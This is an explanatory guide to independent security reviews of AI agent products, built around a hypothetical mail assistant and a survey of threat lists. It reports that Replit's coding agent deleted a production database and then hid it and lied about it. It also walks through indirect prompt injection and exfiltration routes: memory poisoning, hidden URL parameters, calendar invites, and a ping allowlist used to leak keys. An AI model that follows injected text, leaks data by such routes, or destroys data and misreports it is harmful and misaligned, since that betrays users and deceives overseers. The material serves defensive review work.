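# Independent security reviews of AI agent products: threat models, product evidence and written audit questions

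## What is an independent security review of an AI agent product?

In an independent security review of an AI agent product, someone outside the company that makes it examines what an attacker could get the product to do and whether the company's protections work. An agent product is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, together with the code, settings and services around the model. Examples include mail assistants and coding agents that edit files and run commands. The reviewer reports in writing what could go wrong, what the company claims to have done about it, and which of those claims the reviewer confirmed by checking the product.

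AI agents are harder to review than ordinary software in some respects. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a Washington think tank's submission to the US government, lists the differences: an agent may act differently each time it gets the same input, nobody can trace its bad decisions to a line of code, and it is hard to confirm that retraining has removed a weakness. Still, a good part of any agent product is ordinary software, and much of a review concerns that part.

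### One request, followed through the product

In a hypothetical example, a company buys its staff a mail assistant that can read a user's inbox, open web pages, keep notes from one day to the next and send email. On Monday morning, a user asks it to report what came in over the weekend and answer anything urgent from clients.

The user's request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The harness combines the maker's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any saved notes and the user's request into one long text. It sends this text to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to search the inbox for messages since Friday evening. The harness checks the call against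 whatever limits the maker has built, runs it with the user's own access to the mail service, adds the messages it finds to the text, and sends everything to the model again. The model may next request a web page that a client linked to, and then request that an email be sent. The loop runs until the model returns a final answer.

So the model never touches the mailbox. It produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), therefore describes the harness as a natural point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. (The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers.)

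An agent's memory deserves close scrutiny because the harness feeds old notes back into every new session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS. Opening one malicious document or website was enough to plant instructions in the app's saved memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the web address of an invisible image.

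### Prompt injection

That attack began with prompt injection, in which someone gives the model text that overrides what it should be doing. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the agent supplies the malicious text. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Security* that the attacker is the user in a direct injection but whoever supplied the content in an indirect one, where the user is usually the victim.

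For the mail assistant, the obvious indirect attack is a message from a stranger with hidden text telling the agent to collect sensitive mail and forward it. Chhabra and colleagues describe a similar attack using the 2025 EchoLeak flaw, in which a crafted email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why makers can't fix prompt injection the way engineers fixed SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. A language model has no separate channel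 for data. It receives instructions and documents as one stream of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from everything before it.

Developers label which text in the stream came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to respect the labels. This helps, but it doesn't enforce a boundary between the two. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, so a model can treat a web page written like a user's message as if it had the user's authority. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with real powers that an outsider can trick it into misusing. He thinks the risk may never go away entirely, and that designers should limit the damage instead of counting on a complete fix.

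*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of trouble. The attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates overstate how often a stranger sending one email would succeed.

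Models have since improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from that competition series worked on some recent models. Its results suggest that these models may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack until it works.

A reviewer has to ask what happens when an attack does fool the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every security rule outside it. The Frontier Model Forum is less strict. It also wants firm limits outside the model, but it doubts that an agent protected by these alone would be useful enough, and it would add classifiers (programs that flag likely attacks) even though they sometimes miss. For the mail assistant, a fixed list of permitted recipients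 would be a firm limit outside the model. The list holds whatever the model has read, but it is a nuisance whenever a new client writes in.

### The terms a reviewer works with

A threat model is a written description of what needs protection, who might attack it, how they could do so, and which defenses are in place. For the mail assistant, it would list the inbox, the stranger who can write to it, the path from a hostile message to an outgoing one, and any approval step on that path. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that should be trusted to different degrees. The mail assistant has one where incoming mail enters the model's input and another where the model's request to send reaches the harness.

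A control is a measure meant to prevent, limit or detect a threat. A claim is a specific, checkable statement about what the product does or prevents, such as "the assistant never writes to a new outside address without the user's approval". Product evidence is an artefact or observation from the reviewed version (code, configuration, logs, network traffic or a test result), which excludes the maker's security brochure.

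A single wrong entry in a security control can make the claim that relies on it false. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. Its makers had left `ping`, a network utility, on the list of commands that needed no approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` triggers. The design did include an approval step, so a reviewer would have had to check the list itself to find the flaw.

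### How it differs from neighbouring exercises

Several other exercises go by similar names, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by the question each one answers.

In a penetration test, skilled testers try to break in within an agreed time and scope, then list the vulnerabilities they find. They do not have to report on routes they did not try or compare their results with the maker's promises. A security review normally includes some penetration testing.

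A model safety evaluation measures how a model behaves across a set of test situations. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes indirect injection tests in an arena run by Gray Swan, an outside firm, where people attack models in prepared scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The results are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show whom a particular mail product lets that model write to. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports tests of Gemini models with the defences outside the model deliberately switched off. That is sensible for a study of models, but a product review also has to examine those defences.

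A compliance audit checks whether an organisation meets the requirements of a named standard. A company can meet a standard's requirement to review staff access rights every quarter and still ship an assistant that forwards invoices to strangers.

In a self-assessment, the maker answers the questions itself. Its staff know far more about the product than an outside reviewer does, but they also have a launch date to meet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such commercial pressure is a structural conflict of interest. An outside reviewer has less of this conflict, though how much less depends partly on who pays, and usually has much less access.

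An independent security review examines what an attacker could make a specific version of an AI agent product do, and which of the maker's claims about preventing it are true. Brundage and colleagues would call the first part evaluation (measuring a system's properties) and the second verification (confirming specific claims). Their scheme applies to agent products only by analogy, because they discuss audits of companies that develop the most advanced models and leave out firms that only build on those models.

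### What the reviewer gets to see

Access decides how much a finding can mean. Three levels cover most cases.

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | How the product on sale behaves in the cases tried; that a claim is false, if a test breaks it | That a route is closed; why an attack failed; what happens on the maker's servers |
| Account plus documents | How administrator settings change behaviour; what the maker says it built; where documents and behaviour disagree | That the documents describe the code now running |
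| Source code, logs and staff | Whether a check runs before every action of a given kind; how a control performed in past sessions | What happens inside services that other companies run; concealment in places nobody sampled |

Researchers disagree about the value of the lowest level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, in which the auditor sees only a system's outputs, as the minimum for any audit, because outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for adding white-box access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation and internal test results. The positions are closer than the titles suggest, because someone with only a subscription can prove that the mail assistant leaks, by making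 it leak, but cannot prove that it doesn't. For most agent products, the outside-the-box material matters more than the model's weights, because the maker's own controls are in the harness. Casper and colleagues also insist that auditors state what access they had, because readers cannot otherwise interpret the result.

Documents are less useful to a reviewer than their volume suggests. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, note that software documentation easily stops matching the code it describes. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that at the lowest of their four assurance levels, auditors largely take a company's statements at face value and cannot detect gaps between what it documents and what it does. They roughly estimate that an audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at that level and $1 million or more at the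 next, where auditors rely mainly on direct evidence.

Even a maker that gives reviewers full access to its own systems cannot give them access to components it does not own. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security, a vendor in this market, reported that 67% of the MCP servers it counted ran on infrastructure their publishers control, so outsiders could not verify the deployed code.

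### Who controls which part

Three parties share control over an agent's security. The model developer trains the model, including any resistance it has to prompt injection. The product maker writes the harness, picks the model and tools, designs the memory and sets the defaults. The deploying organisation decides which mailboxes to connect, what permissions to grant, which add-ons staff may install and whether anyone reads the logs. One company may fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

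Hayum and colleagues stress that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks. The maker or deployer controls most of the factors they list, from input channels to human checkpoints. A coding agent that takes requests only from trusted employees on internal machines faces very different risks from a customer-facing agent that reads the open web.

Reviewers therefore often get the honest answer "it depends on the customer's settings." That answer becomes useful once the reviewer has recorded the default, tested it, and noted who can change it. The split also makes later investigation harder because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, the logs someone needs may belong to another company in the chain.

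### The stages of a review

1. **Fix the version and scope.** The reviewer records the build, the model behind it, the settings, the connected tools and the dates. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. An app's version number is not enough, because the model can change while the app stays the same.
2. **Model the threats.** The reviewer draws the parts and the trust boundaries, then works out what an attacker at each boundary could reach. The worst arrangement is what practitioners call the lethal trifecta: untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out, all available to one agent in the same session.
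3. **List the claims.** These come from the maker's website, manuals, contracts and replies. "Enterprise-grade security" gives a reviewer nothing to check. A promise that new outside recipients always need approval could turn out to be false, so it goes on the list.
4. **Collect evidence.** For each claim the reviewer looks for the code, configuration, log or traffic that would show it to be true. Conversations with staff (auditors call this inquiry) are a good guide to where to look.
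5. **Test.** The reviewer sends the mail assistant hostile messages, many times over because its behaviour varies, and checks what left the system. The assistant's own summary of what it did is poor evidence, given how many successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the final reply.
6. **Write the answers and grade.** The reviewer goes through the audit questions that apply to the product, marks which ones the maker has answered specifically and in writing, and then marks which of those answers the product evidence confirms. The grade rests on both counts.

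## How does a reviewer build the threat model?

Much of today's threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who once led the design of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) has a team start with "What are we working on?" The team then asks what can go wrong, how it will deal with that and, at the end, whether it did a good job. The wording is deliberately plain. Asking what can go wrong, for instance, saves a team from arguing about what counts as a "threat". He chose "we" so that the people building the product would take part instead of answering to a consultant.

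Shostack concedes in *Who Are “We”?* that he wrote his questions from the maker's side, so their "we" doesn't include an independent reviewer. He separates creators, who have access to the source code and the decision-makers, from analysts, who start from what they can observe, and he suggests that outsiders begin with "What have they delivered?" A reviewer of an agent product usually falls between the two, with some documents and perhaps the code but no power to change the design. The reviewer therefore asks what the maker has already done about a threat and whether it works.

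### Record the version, the settings and the exclusions

The mail assistant from the earlier example reads mail, fetches web pages and keeps a memory. It now also creates calendar events and uses one third-party tool server, which looks up client records in a sales database that another company runs. It can send mail only after the user approves the message on screen.

The reviewer records the build, the model, the administrator settings, the web domains the assistant may visit, and the tool server's version if its operator publishes one. If an administrator can switch approval off, the reviewer's findings about approval apply only to companies that left it on.

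The reviewer then lists the exclusions. A review might leave out the phone app, the mail service's own security and the model provider's servers. Each exclusion needs a line on why it was made and what it might hide, and the excluded part should stay on the diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, works through a sales database whose first diagram shows data going in and nobody reading it. The article says a designer might call the reader out of scope, but that the reader is very much in scope for security. Similarly, the model provider should stay on the diagram because the user's mail ends up on its servers, even though the reviewer can't inspect them.

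### List what the product holds and who can reach it

The mail assistant's assets are the inbox, the calendar, the client records, the memory and the user's reputation, since whoever controls the assistant can write to clients as the user. The harness keeps three data stores: the memory, the log and the credentials. The credentials are a token that lets the harness act as the user in the mail and calendar services, and a key for the tool server. Anyone who steals the token can read the mail without going through the assistant.

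The reviewer can borrow from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) when listing the actors, since it includes a threat model for a very similar email and calendar assistant. That model leaves the user off the list of attackers because the assistant has only the user's own access, so the user gains nothing by tricking it. If everyone in the company shared one key to the client records, the user would go back on the list, because an employee might get the assistant to look up clients they aren't supposed to see. In this example each user has their own key, so the user stays off the list.

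The main attacker is therefore an outsider, who can send the user emails and calendar invitations containing text, images and attachments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* lists three possible goals for this attacker: stealing data, sending mail in the user's name, and deleting or hiding information. The invented assistant has no delete tool, so an attacker can't use it to delete anything. But an attacker could still hide an urgent message by getting the assistant to leave it out of Monday's summary, which doesn't require a tool.

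The reviewer also lists the people who publish the web pages that the assistant reads, and the operator of the tool server, as actors. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the tool server as one of five parts that each need their own list of threats. The other four are the host application with its client, the model, the external data stores and the server that grants permissions. The reviewer includes the operator even if it seems honest, because someone could break into its systems.

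### Draw the data flows

Reviewers usually draw the product as a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the product), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. For threat modelling, Hernan and colleagues add trust boundaries as a fifth. They also give rules for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it, and data can't move from a person to a store without a process in between. The reviewer should treat everything on the far side of a trust boundary as an outsider who may do anything, because an attacker need not use the maker's software.

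In the mail assistant's diagram, the harness is in the middle. The user, the mail service, the calendar service, the web, the tool server and the model provider are outside it. Mail, invitations, web pages and client records flow into the harness and on to the model. The model returns tool calls, which the harness turns into web requests, calendar events, memory notes, queries to the tool server and, with the user's approval, outgoing mail.

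In an agent product, the model connects every input to every output. Unlike in an ordinary office system, an incoming email might influence which client record the sales software opens next, because the email and the request for the record both pass through the model. A reviewer who draws "reading mail" and "browsing the web" as two separate features will miss the path between them.

Diagrams of real products are bigger. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a small company's system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports for them. They counted 10 processes (three using language models), seven data stores, 27 flows and two external entities, then analysed only the parts that interacted with the models. Limiting the analysis this way saves a lot of time but can miss an ordinary bug elsewhere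 that exposes the same data.

The notation is deliberately simple. In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues accept that this simplicity makes the notation easier to adopt but argue that it has significant drawbacks. The basic symbols have no place to record who could have written the text that travels along each arrow, so for an agent it helps to write this next to the arrow.

### Compare it with the maker's own diagram

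The reviewer should draw a diagram of the system from the code and from watching the product run, and only then open the maker's own diagram, which will often already exist. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006) explain in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* that a design diagram often records how its author thinks the system works. A reviewer who starts from it can easily pick up the author's mistakes.

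One tool recovers a diagram from the compiled program and compares it with the designers' diagram. Even for Minesweeper, the small game that came with Windows, the designers' diagram lacked two entry points: the registry, where Windows keeps settings, and the component that enforces parental controls. In a program that looks up internet addresses, the tool found an unexpected flow to a function whose documentation explicitly discouraged its use because of security loopholes, and the developers agreed to act. The existing threat model for that program referred to files that no longer existed.

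Many differences between the design and the code turn out to be harmless. In part of a larger Windows system, an early comparison found 11 matches, 44 items only in the code and 30 only in the design. After an hour with the developer and a few emails with a colleague, the researchers had accounted for all the differences, partly by correcting their own grouping of the code. One component saved its settings by launching another program, which wasn't a security flaw but should have been in the threat model.

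The study is twenty years old and concerns Windows software, so its numbers won't carry over to agents. The problem is probably worse for agents, because each added tool creates a new path from every input the model reads. *Checking security compliance between models and code* (2023) describes a newer approach that compares designs with code in Java projects.

Suppose the mail assistant's maker provides a diagram with a single arrow for outgoing mail, from the approval screen to the mail service. The reviewer asks the assistant to create a calendar event with an outside guest, and the calendar service emails that guest an invitation. The diagram has no arrow for this, and the maker may never have thought of calendar events as a way to send mail.

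A reviewer without the source code can still do part of the comparison by watching network traffic from the user's machine, but this won't reveal connections between the maker's servers and other companies. If the only evidence for an arrow is the maker's word, the reviewer should say so on the diagram.

### Mark the trust boundaries

Trail of Bits (2025), a security consultancy, describes its method in *Threat modeling the TRAIL of Bits way*. Its reviewers place a trust boundary wherever a security control exists, or should exist, between two parts of a system. If they marked only existing controls, the diagram would not show where one is missing. They group the parts that share boundaries into trust zones.

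Reviewers differ on how finely to divide a system. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* splits an AI browser into two main zones, while *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) splits a healthcare system into eight. The healthcare study treats flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure. Hernan and colleagues would spend less time on internal flows but still examine them, partly because the person drawing the boundary may have put it in the wrong place.

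For agents, it is risky to assume that everything inside a zone is safe. Once the harness adds a stranger's email to the model's input, text the stranger wrote is inside the maker's system, next to the user's request. The reviewer should therefore draw a boundary on each side of the model. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) proposes tagging some boundaries as "probabilistic". The tag would suit the boundary where text enters the model, since only the model's training keeps it from treating the stranger's words as instructions.

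After marking the boundaries, the reviewer can list five ways that text written by a stranger could reach the mail assistant: mail, invitations, web pages, answers from the tool server, and memory, if such text was saved there earlier. An attacker could get data out in four ways: mail, web requests, calendar events with outside guests, and queries to the tool server. The model provider also receives nearly everything, but this happens regardless of what an attacker writes.

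### Ask what could go wrong at each crossing

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audit the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. At every boundary, they ask what data the attacker controls, what powerful operation follows once the data has crossed, and which code stands between the two.

For the mail assistant's web requests, the attacker controls the text of an email, the operation is loading a page, and the code in between is whatever function checks the domain. The reviewer can then open the file containing that function and see whether the check works and runs before the page loads. Zhang and colleagues point out that a permission check comes too late if it runs after the action it should prevent.

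Trail of Bits goes through the connections in a similar way but pairs each one with the people who might abuse it, such as a stranger using the mail connection or a dishonest employee of the tool server's operator. Each threat scenario covers one connection across one boundary, and the reviewers combine scenarios later when they write up findings. Combining them is essential with agents because stealing mail, for example, usually takes one crossing in and another out, and neither looks alarming by itself.

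Many reviewers also go through STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft developed for its own products, to avoid relying on whatever comes to mind. Hernan and colleagues apply all six to each process. They check data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities for spoofing and repudiation. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

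- Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. The usual defence is a login, and the mail assistant has one. But a stranger can write an email that sounds like the user, and the model may obey it although the stranger never logged in as anyone.
- Tampering means changing data without authorization. Zhang and colleagues split this into two for agents, because text that corrupts the model's input or memory takes a different route from data that corrupts a tool's arguments. For the mail assistant, these would be a planted memory note and an altered recipient. *STRIDE-AI* extends tampering to poisoned training data, which someone reviewing a product built on another company's model can rarely check.
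- Repudiation means denying responsibility for an action. In an old Microsoft chart, Shostack illustrates it with "I didn't send that email", and with an agent the user may well be telling the truth. A Rose-Hulman handout taken from his 2014 book notes that a denial can be honest or false, so designers should ask what evidence they have. For an agent, that evidence is mostly the log.
- Information disclosure means that someone sees data without permission. The reviewer checks it at each of the four ways out.
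- Denial of service normally means overwhelming a system so that nobody can use it. An attacker can do something similar to the mail assistant with one email, by getting it to skip a client's urgent message.
- Elevation of privilege means having permissions one shouldn't have. *STRIDE-AI* gives jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its restrictions, as the AI version. In the mail assistant, a stranger whose only right is to send the user a message ends up using the user's right to read the whole inbox.

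One attack can fit several of these categories. An email that imitates the user to steal the inbox involves spoofing, elevation of privilege and information disclosure. Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about the labels. The reviewer can write the attack down once, with its route, under whichever category brought it to mind.

Zhang and colleagues left denial of service and repudiation out of their audit. They skipped denial of service because it shows up mainly when a program is running, and they were only reading code. They skipped repudiation because it concerns the quality of the logs, and they were looking for other kinds of weakness. A reviewer who can run the product has no such reason to skip either category.

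STRIDE doesn't guarantee a complete list of threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts using it worked slowly and missed threats. They also applied three methods adapted for generative AI to the same email system, and the threats they found differed by method.

### Why approving outgoing mail isn't enough

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick check for the most dangerous combination of features in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into giving up the private data.

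The mail assistant has private data in its inbox, and anyone can put untrusted content there by emailing the user. It also has the third ingredient, a way to send data out, because the user's approval covers only outgoing mail and the assistant can send data by other routes.

Suppose the assistant could load any web page. On Monday morning, the user asks for the weekend summary. One message contains hidden text telling the assistant to look up the latest prices agreed with a client, then load a page on the stranger's website with the prices added to the end of the page's address. The model requests a mail search and then a web page, as it does many times a day. The stranger's web server records every address requested, so the stranger now has the prices. The approval screen never appears because the assistant hasn't tried to send mail.

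Willison warns that any tool able to make a web request can leak data this way, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. He has also passed on a report in which the firm PromptArmor showed that instructions in one-pixel type on a web page could get Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect passwords and code, then send them out by browsing to a malicious site.

The mail assistant's list of allowed domains is meant to stop this, and if it works, the assistant can't reach the stranger's own website. But an allowed site might redirect the request to another site, or let anyone set up a page and see the addresses that visitors request. Calendar invitations and queries to the tool server can also carry data out. So the trifecta is still there, although an attacker has fewer ways to use it.

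To remove the trifecta, the maker would have to take away one of its three ingredients. For example, the harness could block web requests, outside guests and tool server queries in any session where the assistant has read mail. The assistant could then not open a page that a client linked to, which is part of what the user bought it for. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta. He also notes that when researchers report such a leak, vendors usually fix it by blocking the route the data took out. He has little faith in filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

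*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes another option, in which the assistant chooses its actions before it reads any mail. A stranger's message then can't add a web request, but it may still change the details of a chosen action, such as the recipient or text of a reply.

Approval has limits even for ordinary mail. The same work points out that a careful user could miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that checking a message is much harder through a voice interface. It also warns makers against skipping approval for mail to colleagues. Even if no data leaves the company, a stranger could get the assistant to email a coworker asking them to approve something sensitive or ignore an alert.

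### Rank the threats

The reviewer can't test everything with equal care, so the next step is to decide what to test first. Trail of Bits considers how severe each threat would be and how difficult it would be for each kind of attacker to carry out. Both depend on the product. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives an example using CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. An attack that wastes a model's computing budget scored higher when the scenario changed so that the attacker needed no special privileges. A reviewer therefore shouldn't copy a severity score from a published list without checking that the circumstances match.

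*STRIDE-AI* calculates a risk score and calls anything above 20 critical. Such scores make threats easy to sort, but a reviewer rarely has good data on how likely an attack is, so three levels are probably as precise as the evidence allows. For the mail assistant, the reviewer asks whether a stranger could attempt the attack just by sending an email, and whether success would expose private data or let the attacker act through the assistant. A threat is high if both answers are yes, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. The ranks ignore the maker's controls because nobody has checked yet that they work.

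| Threat and route | Asset | Control the maker describes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant load a web address containing private mail | Inbox | List of allowed domains | High |
| A stranger's email makes it create an event with private text and an outside guest | Inbox and calendar | Approval, if it covers invitations | High |
| A stranger's email alters a message that the user then approves | Inbox and the user's good name | Approval | High |
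| A stranger's email plants an instruction in memory | Memory and all later sessions | Block on memory writes from mail | High |
| A page on an allowed site plants an instruction in memory | Memory and all later sessions | None | Medium |
| The tool server returns hidden instructions, or its operator misuses the queries | Client records and inbox | None | Medium |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary | The user's knowledge of the inbox | None | Medium |
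| An employee sends a damaging email and blames the assistant | The company's ability to investigate | Log of tool calls | Low |

A customer might rank these threats differently. A law firm would worry more about a missed message than a shop would, since the firm could miss a deadline and lose a case. Hernan and colleagues caution that the further someone is from the customer, the harder it is to know what risks the customer will tolerate. An outside reviewer is far from the customer, and should therefore publish the reasoning behind the ranks so that customers can redo them.

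### Turn the threats into claims

The reviewer turns each threat into a claim that a single observation could prove false, because a threat describes something that might happen, which is hard to test directly. If the maker has described a control, the reviewer writes down what it is supposed to guarantee and agrees the wording with the maker before testing starts, so that the maker can't later claim to have meant something else.

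The mail assistant gives four claims:

- C1: The assistant sends no mail without the user's approval. An unapproved calendar invitation would break this claim, since the guest receives it as an email. So would a message that changes between approval and sending.
- C2: The assistant fetches pages only from allowed domains. One page loaded through a redirect to some other site would be enough to disprove it.
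- C3: Incoming mail cannot write to memory. An email never calls the memory tool itself, so the claim has to cover what the model does after reading one. It's false if text from a message ends up in memory, or if the model saves a note because a message told it to.
- C4: The assistant logs every tool call with its arguments and the user's identity. A log entry for a web request that leaves out the end of the address would break the claim, because the stolen data may be in exactly that part.

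C3 is the most ambitious of the four claims because of the word "cannot". The harness could guarantee C3 fairly simply by refusing all memory writes once a session has read any mail. If the maker relies on the model to recognise suspicious notes, the maker can only claim that such writes are rare, and the reviewer should ask for C3 to be reworded before testing it.

The reviewer should test C4 early, even though it comes from the lowest-ranked threat. A complete log will help in checking the other three claims, but if calls are missing, a clean log is no evidence that nothing went wrong.

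Some threats remain even if all four claims are true. C1 still holds if a user approves a message with data hidden in it, and C2 still holds if an allowed site passes data on to a stranger. C3 covers mail but not web pages. Three threats in the table have no control, so the reviewer has no claim to test for them. The reviewer instead asks the maker in writing what it does about each one, and reports the gap if the answer is nothing.

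Shostack's last question is whether the team did a good job. Hernan and colleagues admit that nobody has a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. The reviewer can at least check that each crossing on the diagram has either a threat or a written reason for not having one, and that each threat ranked high has a claim or an open question attached. The reviewer will need to repeat this check whenever the maker adds a tool.

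## Do the published threat lists for agents find what matters?

The reviewer of the mail assistant has eight threats but no good way to tell what is missing. A published threat list can help find the gaps, because its authors have seen other products go wrong. Several such lists for agents have come out since early 2025. They overlap heavily, and the easiest way to judge them is to apply them to the mail assistant.

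### OWASP's seventeen threats

OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) first listed 15 threats, and version 1.1, released in December 2025, lists 17. Each threat has a number, a description, suggested defences and usually attack scenarios. For example, T1 is memory poisoning, and T10 is overwhelming the person who approves the agent's actions.

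Six questions help the reviewer narrow the list: whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on logins, needs people in order to do its job, and works with other agents. Each "yes" adds a group of threats. For the mail assistant, only the last answer is no, which removes the three threats specific to multi-agent systems and leaves 14. The reviewer can dismiss a few more by hand, such as T11, which concerns agents that write and run code.

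The rest of the list includes threats that the reviewer missed. Under T15, human manipulation, OWASP describes an attacker who uses indirect prompt injection to make a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own. The user trusts the answer and pays the wrong account. A stranger could try this on the mail assistant with one email, and the assistant wouldn't have to send anything. The reviewer's ranking rule would rate this threat only medium, because no private data leaves and the attacker takes no action through the assistant. A company that pays invoices from its inbox should probably rank it higher.

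Under T10, a stranger could also send dozens of messages that each lead the assistant to propose a reply, until the user approves replies without reading them. The claim that the assistant sends no mail without approval would still be true, but the approval would protect the user much less.

Other entries add little. Tool misuse (T2), goal manipulation (T6) and one identity spoofing scenario (T9) all describe someone planting instructions that make an agent misuse its powers. The reviewer already lists that threat in several rows, and choosing a T-number for it wouldn't change how anyone tests it.

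### The Top 10, and where incidents end up

OWASP also publishes a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications as a starting point for people who build and defend agents (OWASP, 2025). Its headings are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

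Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and insisted that its risks are not theoretical. They named an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten, including EchoLeak for goal hijack. They described the other four (privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and human trust) only in general terms.

Some real incidents fit more than one of these headings. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) uses this as the example of a rogue agent and reports the chief executive's remark that the agent "hid it and lied about it". The longer OWASP list classes the same case as a supply chain attack, which OWASP attributes to poor separation between test and production systems, unsandboxed tools and unvalidated prompts.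 The two lists also differ on Amazon Q, a coding assistant into which an attacker inserted a destructive prompt through its public code repository. The Top 10 classes this as tool misuse, while the longer list classes it as a supply chain attack.

The heading can change which controls a reviewer looks for. A reviewer worried about rogue agents might ask how the maker monitors unusual behaviour, while one who had read the other account would ask whether the agent's credentials work on the production database. The second question is much quicker to settle and probably closer to what went wrong at Replit.

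### Layers, techniques and an extra letter

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents a different approach called MAESTRO. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where users meet the product. The reviewer asks what could go wrong in each layer in turn.

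Much of MAESTRO won't apply to a small product. Huang lists 13 threats in the ecosystem layer alone, including false marketplace ratings and manipulation of agents' prices. The mail assistant has neither a marketplace nor a price per task. But the observability layer includes private data leaking through logs, a threat the reviewer should have caught. The maker claims that the log keeps every tool call with its arguments. If that's true, the log contains text from a lot of private mail, and the threat table has no row for someone reading the log.

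OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but chose not to follow it, partly because a formal method can put off newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine-learning threats. OWASP lets practitioners choose the method that suits them.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks in ATLAS, which groups techniques under tactics, meaning the attacker's goals. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Zenity, which sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques.

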